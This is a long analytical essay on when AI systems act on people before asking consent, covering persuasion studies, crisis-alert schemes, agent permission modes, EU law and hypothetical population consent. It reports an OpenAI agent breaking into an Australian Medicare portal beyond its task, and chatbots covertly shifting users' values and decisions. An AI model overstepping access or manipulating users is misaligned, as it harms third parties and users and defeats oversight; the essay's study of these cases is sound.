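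Under the last and most cautious rule, an AI may change someone only if the person she is now and every person she might become would accept the result as no worse than being left alone. Many maths lessons would pass, but Bob's case fails because his original self objects.

Most of these rules protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has exercised she is energetic and glad, and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would say that the nudge is fine, or at least much better than turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, someone has to judge which changes are good for people. Howard's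 comparison of possible futures required the same kind of judgment.

These cases and their numbers are invented. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people, or by how much.

### How long do the changes last?

Several studies from 2026 measured real changes, and the two that tested how long shifts in values last seem to disagree. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight mildly immoral acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

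For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. If she had rated the act above 5, it argued for leniency, and if she had rated it below 5, it argued for strictness. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more. The average ratings were:

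| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

An effect size divides a change by how much people's scores typically vary, and by convention 0.8 is large. The shift toward leniency had an effect size of about 0.8 just after the conversation and 1.1 two weeks later. The shift toward strictness had an effect size of about 1.6 just after the conversation.

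The evidence for an immediate effect is convincing, but the lasting effect is less certain. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where ratings would drift anyway. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the persuaded ratings with neutral-chat ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversation, only the persuaded ratings had moved. Over the next two weeks, the persuaded ratings stayed about where they were, but the high neutral-chat ratings fell, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Some of the two-week change would therefore probably have happened without the persuasion.

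Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants didn't notice the influence. That conclusion goes a little too far, because nobody asked them whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and a person can notice that and still like the conversation.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a change that faded within the hour. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers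 instructed the chatbots to help people think and never to recommend anything or argue for any value.

People who had talked to a chatbot still shifted toward personal concerns, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. They shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale than people who only read, an effect size of 0.37 to 0.51. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI. A typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift faded within minutes.

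The two results are compatible, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. Only one of the chatbots was trying to change people's minds. Teng and colleagues also asked about the same act each time, so participants could remember an argument about that manager or the number they had given last time. The American participants answered new questions, about their general priorities, after a new dilemma. Someone can decide that one manager did nothing very wrong without caring less about fairness. Drift toward the middle also probably accounts for part of the lasting change in Hong Kong.

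These two experiments don't show which difference matters most. To find out, researchers could have a chatbot either argue for a position or merely help people think. They could then test both the specific judgement and the general values two weeks later, using comparison ratings that start at the same level.

For consent, the lasting result is more worrying. A system that has sold someone's shares will ask her about that sale, as Teng and colleagues asked about that manager, and it may well have a reason to argue for a particular answer. But a temporary shift can be enough to change her answer if the system asks before the shift fades.

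### Decisions that move while opinions of the AI don't

A company may not be able to detect manipulation by asking users what they think of its system. In the dilemma experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose values had shifted. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found something similar with investment choices. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The stocks came from real market data and were about equally good investments, so no ranking was correct. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

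For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their values and background, while using the same evidence and recommending the same ranking as it did for the others. Of these participants, 59.2 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and their odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking were about twice as high. Yet they didn't rate the AI as any more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the others did. The researchers separately tested matching the AI's tone to participants' personalities, which had no reliable effect on the rankings.

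People did say they felt more influenced when the arguments were tailored to them, but this awareness didn't stop them from moving toward the AI's position. The participants who had disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest toward it, while judging its advice to be less correct. They moved further partly because they had further to go, but it is still odd that people followed the advice more when they thought less of it. It means that a low opinion of an AI system is not much protection against its influence.

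The woman with the shares is in much the same position. Her system has information about her savings, her fears and what she is proud of, and it could present the sale in those terms. Asking her afterward how much the system influenced her would be more useful than asking whether she trusts it, which may reveal nothing.

### Regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than situations designed by researchers. They had AI classifiers read 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

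Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's cautious estimate for a large chatbot, that would be about 76,000 every day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

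The classifiers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted to a partner or relative.

The people who had sent messages often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing. A likely reason is that someone who sends a bad message sees what she has done when a former partner gets angry or blocks her, while someone who believes her colleagues are spying on her can fit almost anything they do into that belief.

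Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms, and in those where people had actually adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where people showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own. That exception is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up.

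The evidence is also limited because users choose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covers all of it, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted something a month later or never came back to say so. Still, the pattern fits Bob's case uncomfortably well, because the people whose beliefs had changed gave high ratings, while the low ratings came from people who could still tell something had gone wrong.

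Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Theirs had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, choosing the replies the model scored highest didn't make such behaviour much more or less common. So ordinary training may not encourage the behaviour as strongly as users' own ratings would, but it doesn't reliably prevent it either.

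### Limits on influence

One remedy is to limit how far an AI may change people, whatever they say about it afterward. Such a limit needs a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use inaction. Under their definition, an AI influences someone if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently than if it had done nothing. This covers accidental effects as well as deliberate ones, so it fits Kumar's point that people can manipulate each other without meaning to.

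A total ban on influence would be absurd, since it would rule out tutors and therapists. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and argue that developers should keep this influence within bounds, so that people's values stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs and are ones they endorse on reflection. They distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to basic values. This suggests stricter limits on influencing the deeper layers, since changing how much someone cares about her family does much more to her than changing what she feels like eating tonight.

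The requirement of reflective endorsement is weak because an AI might influence the reflection too. Altered Bob could think hard about his new beliefs and endorse them all. The limit on the amount of influence is therefore more useful, because someone can check it without asking Bob whether he approves.

A company could estimate how much its system changes people by withholding it from some users chosen at random. Suppose software that manages savings gives no advice to one customer in twenty. After a year, researchers ask all the customers the same questions about risk and about how much they want software to decide for them. If the customers who got advice are much keener on letting software decide than those who didn't, the system probably caused the difference. The FEAST trial used a comparison group in the same way.

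This method measures average changes, so it can't show whether the system changed one particular woman. It could also miss large changes that cancel out, as when a system makes half its users bolder and half more timid. The comparison also has to start before the system starts influencing people. Bob goes back to his original views when the system leaves him alone, but if his new views were permanent, a comparison that began today would count them as his original ones.

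Measuring the influence also doesn't show whether it was good. The customers may have learned something true about investing, and Diana's trainer changes her as much as the conspiracy theories change Bob. People can use a limit to decide when to start questioning an influence, but they still have to judge whether it was good.

### Waiting before asking

If an AI's influence fades, it might help to wait before asking someone whether she approves. The dilemma experiment supports this, since people's values had gone back to normal by the next task. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that two weeks may be too short when the chatbot argued about the same thing the person is later asked about. Neither experiment was about consent, so they give only a rough idea of how long to wait.

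Waiting would work only if the system stopped influencing the person in the meantime. An assistant that talks to its user every morning could keep renewing its influence, and a delay would give it more time to do so. It would have to avoid the subject completely or, better, another system would take over during the wait.

Time alone also changes people. They get used to what has happened and build on it, like the man who married and had a daughter after his assistant turned down a job for him. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people choose something, they often come to value it more and the rejected option less. The longer anyone waits to ask, the less a refusal can undo. The woman might be able to buy her shares back the same evening for nearly the price she got, but perhaps not two weeks later.

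Both problems become smaller if approval and objection follow different rules. The system should tell her at once what it has done and, if she objects, reverse the sale immediately. If she approves, nobody should treat that as final until she has had some time away from the system and a chance to change her mind. Kumar asks for something like this when he says that a single round of agreement is too simple, and that people need room to notice things they couldn't have foreseen. Under this rule, the company can never be quite sure that a customer's approval will last, but it is fair for the company to bear that uncertainty because it chose to act first.

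### Letting someone else ask

The system that acted is poorly placed to ask people whether they minded, because it controls the question and people may depend on its help. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. That may help someone who has simply got carried away, but a check-in by the same assistant has the weakness Kumar describes.

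An independent interviewer would do better than the system. In the CATCH trial, parents told outside interviewers about a shock that hospital staff hadn't reported. An interviewer can also tell the woman facts that the system left out and ask how she would have felt if it had messaged her at two o'clock.

Even an independent interviewer can affect the answer by how she words the question. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when researchers described its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the results were the same. So the interviewer's wording needs checking too, and the company shouldn't choose or pay her in a way that rewards her for getting a yes.

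The larger problem is that an interviewer can only question the person as he is now. Honest questions can reveal fear, politeness or missing information, but they can't bring back an opinion he no longer holds. If she asks Bob whether he minds having become a conspiracy theorist, he will honestly tell her that it was the best thing that ever happened to him. Many of the readers who kept their promoted books after the researchers had told them everything may have been just as sincere.

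The interviewer needs a record of what the woman wanted before the AI acted. If she had written down in January which decisions she wanted to make herself, and someone other than the AI company had kept the document, the interviewer could show it to her and ask what had changed her mind. She might have a good answer, and the document shouldn't be binding, because people are allowed to change. But if she can't explain the change, or explains it in the system's own phrases, her approval should count for much less.

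It may be easier to reduce the system's power than to correct for it afterward. Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to shrink the gap in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. Some of that is practical now. In the stock experiment, the AI was much less persuasive when it couldn't fit its arguments to people's values and background. A rule could forbid a system from using what it knows about someone when it asks her to approve what it has done. The system would have to send her the same plain message it sends everyone else, with the price it got for her shares, the current price, and a button to buy them back.

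## Where do AI systems already act before asking, and which rules apply?

AI systems already alert a friend that someone may be suicidal, spend a user's money, or break into a stranger's computer without asking the person affected at the time. In some of these cases, the person had agreed beforehand to that kind of act. Afterward, companies usually tell people what happened or let them look it up, but they rarely ask for consent.

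### Alerts about users who seem to be in danger

OpenAI lets adult ChatGPT users choose someone the company may contact if the user seems likely to harm themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who receives an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept. If that person declines, the user can name someone else.

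Later, software may detect that the user is talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then tells her that OpenAI may notify her contact, and suggests ways to contact him herself. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging him to check on her. To protect her privacy, the message leaves out what she wrote. OpenAI justifies the scheme on the grounds that contact with other people helps protect against suicide.

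By choosing a contact, the user consents in advance to alerts, but ChatGPT warns her about each one without asking. She can remove the contact at any time, though OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so after the warning would stop an alert that reviewers are already considering. If so, someone in a crisis could cancel the protection she set up when she was well. Otherwise, OpenAI would be overriding her refusal at the time, which is hard to defend unless she is in no fit state to refuse, and reviewers would have to judge that from a conversation.

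A user can't take back an alert once it has gone to her contact. If she was only writing a sad short story, she can explain this to him, but he may go on worrying about her. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but it gives no figures for false alarms or for people in danger whom the software misses. Human reviewers can catch some false alarms but not the missed cases, because the software never shows them those conversations.

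Adults can choose a contact they trust to be alerted, but teenagers have less control over who hears about them. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents can't normally read a teenager's conversations, but the company may notify them if its software and reviewers see possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe. These alerts require the parent and teenager to have linked their accounts. The teenager has to accept the link and can remove it later, though the parent is notified if he does. An alert goes to a parent even if trouble with that parent is what is upsetting the teenager.

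Users have no comparable choice about reports to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said its reviewers might report someone who posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it wasn't reporting self-harm cases to the police at the time, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

In the best-known error under this policy, OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police, and the user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After meeting Canadian ministers in early 2026, the company said it would report the account if it found it today. A lower threshold for reporting should catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send officers to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Someone whom OpenAI reports by mistake may not learn of it until the police arrive, when she can only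 try to clear her name.

### Agents with permission to act

Personal agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as booking a trip or answering email. OpenAI announced personal agents called dots in *Introducing dots* in September 2026. A dot is always on, has its own computer and works in whatever apps its user connects. Bonk (2026) reports in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that a feature called Wallet has let ChatGPT's agents make purchases since November.

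A user can give an AI agent two kinds of permission. She gives standing permission when she agrees in advance to a type of act, such as letting it spend up to £50 a week on groceries. She approves a single act when, for example, the agent shows her the basket and she presses a button to buy it. Both are forms of prior consent, but standing permission covers acts she hasn't seen yet, so a lot depends on how clearly she has described them.

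OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot may do by itself, review its work and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write Custom Rules, and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. The woman with the shares could presumably use such a rule to make her system ask before selling anything.

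Vague permission is risky, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users not to give instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything." A user who writes that has agreed to let the agent send some replies, but has hardly agreed to let it accept a job offer.

Companies could avoid this problem by having agents ask about every important step. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's agent asks before it buys something or sends an email, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, embarrassed the company by spending $31 on a dozen eggs while a *Washington Post* columnist was testing it.

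The trouble with frequent questions is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for the programming tool Claude Code, treats this as a choice between convenience and oversight. Users can pick from several modes, including these four:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking | When Anthropic recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in its working folders, and a few other actions | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
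| Accept edits | Also change files and run common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
| Auto | Everything, with safety checks in the background | Long tasks, or to reduce "prompt fatigue" |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines only |

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews many of Claude's actions in place of the user. This may well prevent more accidents than relying on a tired programmer who approves requests without looking at them. The second model can judge whether an action looks safe or fits the user's request, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. Users consent by choosing the mode, but in recent versions most interactive sessions start in auto mode, so some users may never have made that choice.

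In every mode, Anthropic's tool blocks actions the user has forbidden, even if she has switched off the other checks. A refusal therefore takes priority over any general permission. Dougherty thinks people should likewise give a refusal priority over conflicting consent given at another time. The tool also asks before deleting critical folders, although users of the most permissive mode can turn this check off.

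An employee who uses an AI agent built by a colleague may be relying on that colleague's judgment about which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* covers agents that employees build and share at work. By default, these agents need a human's approval before they change anything, but whoever built the agent can alter that.

A user can usually review what an agent has done, but the act stands even if she never approves it. Whether she can undo it depends on what the agent did. She can often restore an edited file, and she may be able to reverse a purchase. Beeble, a company blog, reports that Visa will apply its normal dispute rules when an agent buys something the cardholder didn't intend to authorise. She can't take back an email that someone has already read, and the recipient never agreed to deal with an agent.

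### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and testing. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, notes that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

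OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, or deleted anything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

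Nobody asked Services Australia, which runs the site, for consent before or after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs, but it didn't tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

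According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited so that it could finish investigating and give a detailed account, but now says it should have shared early findings sooner. The agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, so for at least four weeks OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government website that other intruders could have used. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for the agency to start fixing it.

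The agency learned of the access too late to refuse it. It could repair the site, investigate and decide whether to accept OpenAI's offer of a briefing. It also had to start from OpenAI's description of what the agent had done, much as the forum's moderators in the Zurich experiment first learned about the AI accounts from the researchers who had run them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded, and promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response team. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the incident "obviously unacceptable".

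Better permission settings wouldn't have solved this problem. Whoever gave the agent its task could let it use OpenAI's computers and money, but couldn't consent on behalf of Services Australia. Likewise, a dot's user can let it do many things with her own accounts, but she can't authorise it to do anything with her neighbour's.

### European rules on testing AI on people

The European Union's AI Act has a consent rule for companies that test "high-risk" AI in the real world. High-risk AI includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. According to the Act's preamble, such tests can speed up development, and people need guarantees in return.

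Under Article 60, a company that wants to try out software for ranking job applicants before putting it on sale must send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and may be extended by six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

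Under Article 61, applicants must give informed consent before they take part. An applicant's silence doesn't count as consent, although the authority's silence may count as approval. The company must explain the purpose and length of the test, how to leave it, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or ignored. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Withdrawing doesn't affect what the company has already done, so here too, refusing later mainly limits what the company can do next.

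The Act makes one exception, for law enforcement. The police may run a test without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. For example, suspects might behave differently if they were told about software that looks for signs of hidden crime. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterward. The ban on negative effects is strict, but nobody can know when the test begins whether its outcome will comply. The safest way to comply is for officers not to act on anything the software produces.

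The EU amended the Act in 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says the changes were adopted on 8 July and took effect on 27 July. Before then, companies could run these tests outside specially supervised schemes only for systems that were high-risk because of their purpose, such as the hiring software, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The new *Article 60a* lets member states also allow tests of AI in certain products that have their own EU safety laws, including cars and aircraft. States that do so must adopt a framework for the tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions.

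Individual consent is harder to arrange for products such as test cars than for software that reads CVs, because a company can't ask every pedestrian a car might pass the way it can ask every applicant.

According to AKOS, the amendment also bans selling or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Asking the person later is no defence under such a ban, because making the image is already the harm the law tries to prevent.

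Article 61 wouldn't have helped much in any of the three kinds of case above. Its consent rule covers tests that companies run before a system goes on sale, and ChatGPT's alerts and dots are finished products. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, organisations that use those systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people they are doing so, but the Act won't require their consent.

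The Medicare agent fits the rules badly for another reason. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agent did reach the real world, but Article 60 describes planned tests of particular high-risk systems, with participants whom a company can identify and ask. A company that doesn't know its agent is about to enter someone's server can't ask the owner first. Rules against breaking into computers and duties to report incidents quickly would protect the owner better.

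### When someone's life is at stake

Article 6 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets organisations use personal data without consent when necessary to protect someone's "vital interests". The preamble describes these as interests essential for life. A hospital could rely on this rule to look up an unconscious patient's allergies.

This ground also covers risks to someone else's life, but the preamble says that organisations should generally use it in that case only if they clearly can't rely on another one. Otherwise a company might justify reading everyone's messages by arguing that one could contain a threat.

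Article 9 gives health information stronger protection. A company can use it on the vital-interests ground only if the person is also physically or legally incapable of giving consent. This affects crisis alerts, because a conversation about suicide usually reveals something about the user's health. A woman who writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops replying may well be incapable of consenting. If she is instead calmly explaining to a chatbot why her sister mustn't find out, she could be in just as much danger, but she can still say no, so the vital-interests ground gives the company much weaker support for contacting her sister.

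Trusted Contact avoids part of this difficulty because users agree to it in advance. But the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. If OpenAI relies on a European user's consent, and she removes her contact after ChatGPT warns her, she would be withdrawing that consent, and the company would need another legal ground to send the alert.

The GDPR doesn't require anyone to seek consent after saving a life. Organisations must tell people how they use their data, and people have a right to object to some uses, but not to those based on vital interests. The emergency itself permits the act, but only as far as the act is necessary. The same would have been true for Malette's doctor if Malette had carried no card. If a company could protect someone just as well by persuading her to ring a friend, it would not need to contact the friend itself.

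### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own initiative than when it follows instructions. For example, it compares Claude to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so at the client's request. An AI that sells a woman's shares without permission is like the adviser who acts unprompted.

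Claude's constitution says that stopping to ask can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should look for ways to reduce these delays, such as leaving a question for someone while continuing other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It should be especially careful about destructive steps. Pausing is usually most worthwhile just before one, because a mistake can spread through everything that follows.

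Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own if the people it works for have forbidden them, or would forbid them if asked. This is a cautious use of hypothetical consent, because predicting that someone would agree doesn't automatically give Claude permission.

If Claude comes across something that looks seriously wrong, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than intervene dramatically. Claude often sees only part of a situation and can't go away and check the facts. Someone may be feeding it false evidence to provoke it into acting, and many copies of the same model could repeat one mistake. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI addresses some of the same worries about crisis alerts by having a person check each case before anyone outside the company hears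 of it.

Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, has asked models to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". Before a long task, the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which costs and other side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and should check with the user if unsure whether she would accept a side effect. Agreeing on the scope beforehand makes the user's standing permission more informed, because she has at least thought about what could go wrong.

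The Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. If someone is in immediate danger, a model should consider offering unsolicited advice. The person can still decide whether to follow it.

Neither company tells its models they may take a serious step because the user will probably approve later. But these documents only help if a model follows them. OpenAI had published its Model Spec long before June 2026, and its agent still broke into the Medicare site. Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained that agent or which safeguards it left off, and had to rely on OpenAI to notice the break-in.

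## Can a whole population be asked afterward?

Suppose an AI system releases genetically modified mosquitoes that can't carry malaria. They breed with wild mosquitoes, and within a few years malaria disappears from countries where a billion people live. Nobody asked those people first. Afterward, the company that runs the system holds a vote, and 95 percent of them approve.

Few governments win an election with 95 percent of the vote, but when a billion people are asked, the other 5 percent is 50 million people who didn't approve, about the population of Spain. If the act had reached all 8 billion or so people, the same percentage would be 400 million. In a group this large, somebody will object to almost anything. Some of those who didn't approve may not have answered. Others think humans have no business redesigning wild animals, and good news about malaria won't change their minds.

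A patient who wakes up in an emergency trial can withdraw from it, but these people would have to leave their countries, and the mosquitoes might spread to wherever they moved. Nobody can remove the mosquitoes only for those who object.

Some people will also have died before the vote. Nearly 8 in every 1,000 people die each year worldwide, so if the company waits five years, it will miss nearly 40 million of the original billion. These missing votes matter most when the act itself kills people, because killing everyone who would have objected would make the vote unanimous. If the act killed 100 million people and 95 percent of the survivors approved, the company could still announce 95 percent approval, even though 145 million of the original billion never approved.

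### What a majority can approve

A person who consents waives only her own right. So if 950 million people in a population of one billion say yes, they can't consent for the other 50 million. If consent were the only possible justification for an act that affects everyone, a single refusal would block it.

A government could put the mosquito programme to a vote beforehand, and if a majority approved it, the people who lost would have some reason to accept the result. They would have had the same vote as everyone else and a chance to argue their case, and they could try to end the programme later. A majority can decide what to do about public marshes this way, but it would need far more than a vote to justify putting implants in people who refuse them.

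A vote held afterward offers the losers much less than one held beforehand, because they can't prevent the release or undo it. The majority can decide whether the company may release more mosquitoes and whether it must pay compensation. Those who approve can drop their own complaints but not anyone else's.

The company might even influence who votes. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers digital minds, which are AI systems that might one day have moral claims of their own and get the vote. A digital mind could copy itself, and its copies might all vote the same way. If 600 million people objected to an act and 400 million approved, 250 million approving copies would reverse the result. Societies would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever could pay for copies.

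In a vote about a past act, the company could count only people who were alive when it happened. That would stop the company from creating its own supporters, but it would also exclude younger people, who will live with the result longest.

### What representatives can approve

A parliament could authorise the mosquitoes beforehand and set conditions, such as a trial on one island. It could also leave the decision to an expert body, as countries leave interest rates to central banks. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that such delegation works because legislatures or voters can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take their powers back. If an AI understood its supervisors far better than they understood it, they might no longer be able to do any of this.

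A better decision-maker also isn't automatically entitled to decide. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who warns against treating an expert as a boss. He also draws on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it badly. On Pettit's view, a kind AI that nobody could challenge would still dominate people, even if they were grateful to it, until they gained real control over it.

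After the release, a parliament could adopt the programme as public policy and protect the company from lawsuits. Parliaments have sometimes passed indemnity laws like this for officials who broke the law in an emergency. Such a law can settle who owes what, much as ratification does, but it doesn't show that the company was entitled to bypass parliament. One country's parliament also can't excuse the harm the mosquitoes caused in a neighbouring country, and no world parliament exists that could. Community consultation can't make up for this, since it doesn't count as consent even in a local medical trial.

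### What people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes another way to speak for humanity. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so anyone who wants to help Fred would give him box B.

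Most questions are harder, and Yudkowsky lists three things that should make the AI less confident. The AI may be unable to predict what someone would want ("spread"), the person's wishes may contradict each other ("muddle"), or the conclusion may be very hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance").

A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent, so the AI wouldn't simply follow the majority. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

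Under these rules, predicted regret could easily block an action, but predicted approval would authorise it only if agreement were strong and clear. Ending malaria might be allowed, depending on how deeply the objectors cared. Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules before he published them. He decided that they might suit a society people later chose to live in, but that building them in from the start could make his first attempt too hard to replace.

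Even a careful forecast is only hypothetical consent, because the AI works out people's answer and nobody gives it. It is a poor excuse afterward, since it hardly helps to tell 50 million protesters that they would approve if they were wiser. Yudkowsky rejects such claims when one human makes them about another. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI that could examine Fred's mind. Its forecast might well be better than a politician's, but Fred would be no more able to check it.

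Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's reflective wishes opposed the whole arrangement. But it would have to use the same method to discover that opposition.

People's wishes might also conflict. If they do, Yudkowsky says the AI should stop, visibly and safely, instead of guessing. In an online discussion titled *CEV*, one commenter argued that agreement gets harder the further anyone extrapolates from what people want now. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the theory neglects politics before such an AI exists. This is a serious gap, because somebody has to choose the method before it can produce any answers. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers would choose the starting point. They would need permission for that from people as they are now.

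### Does superintelligence need humanity's permission?

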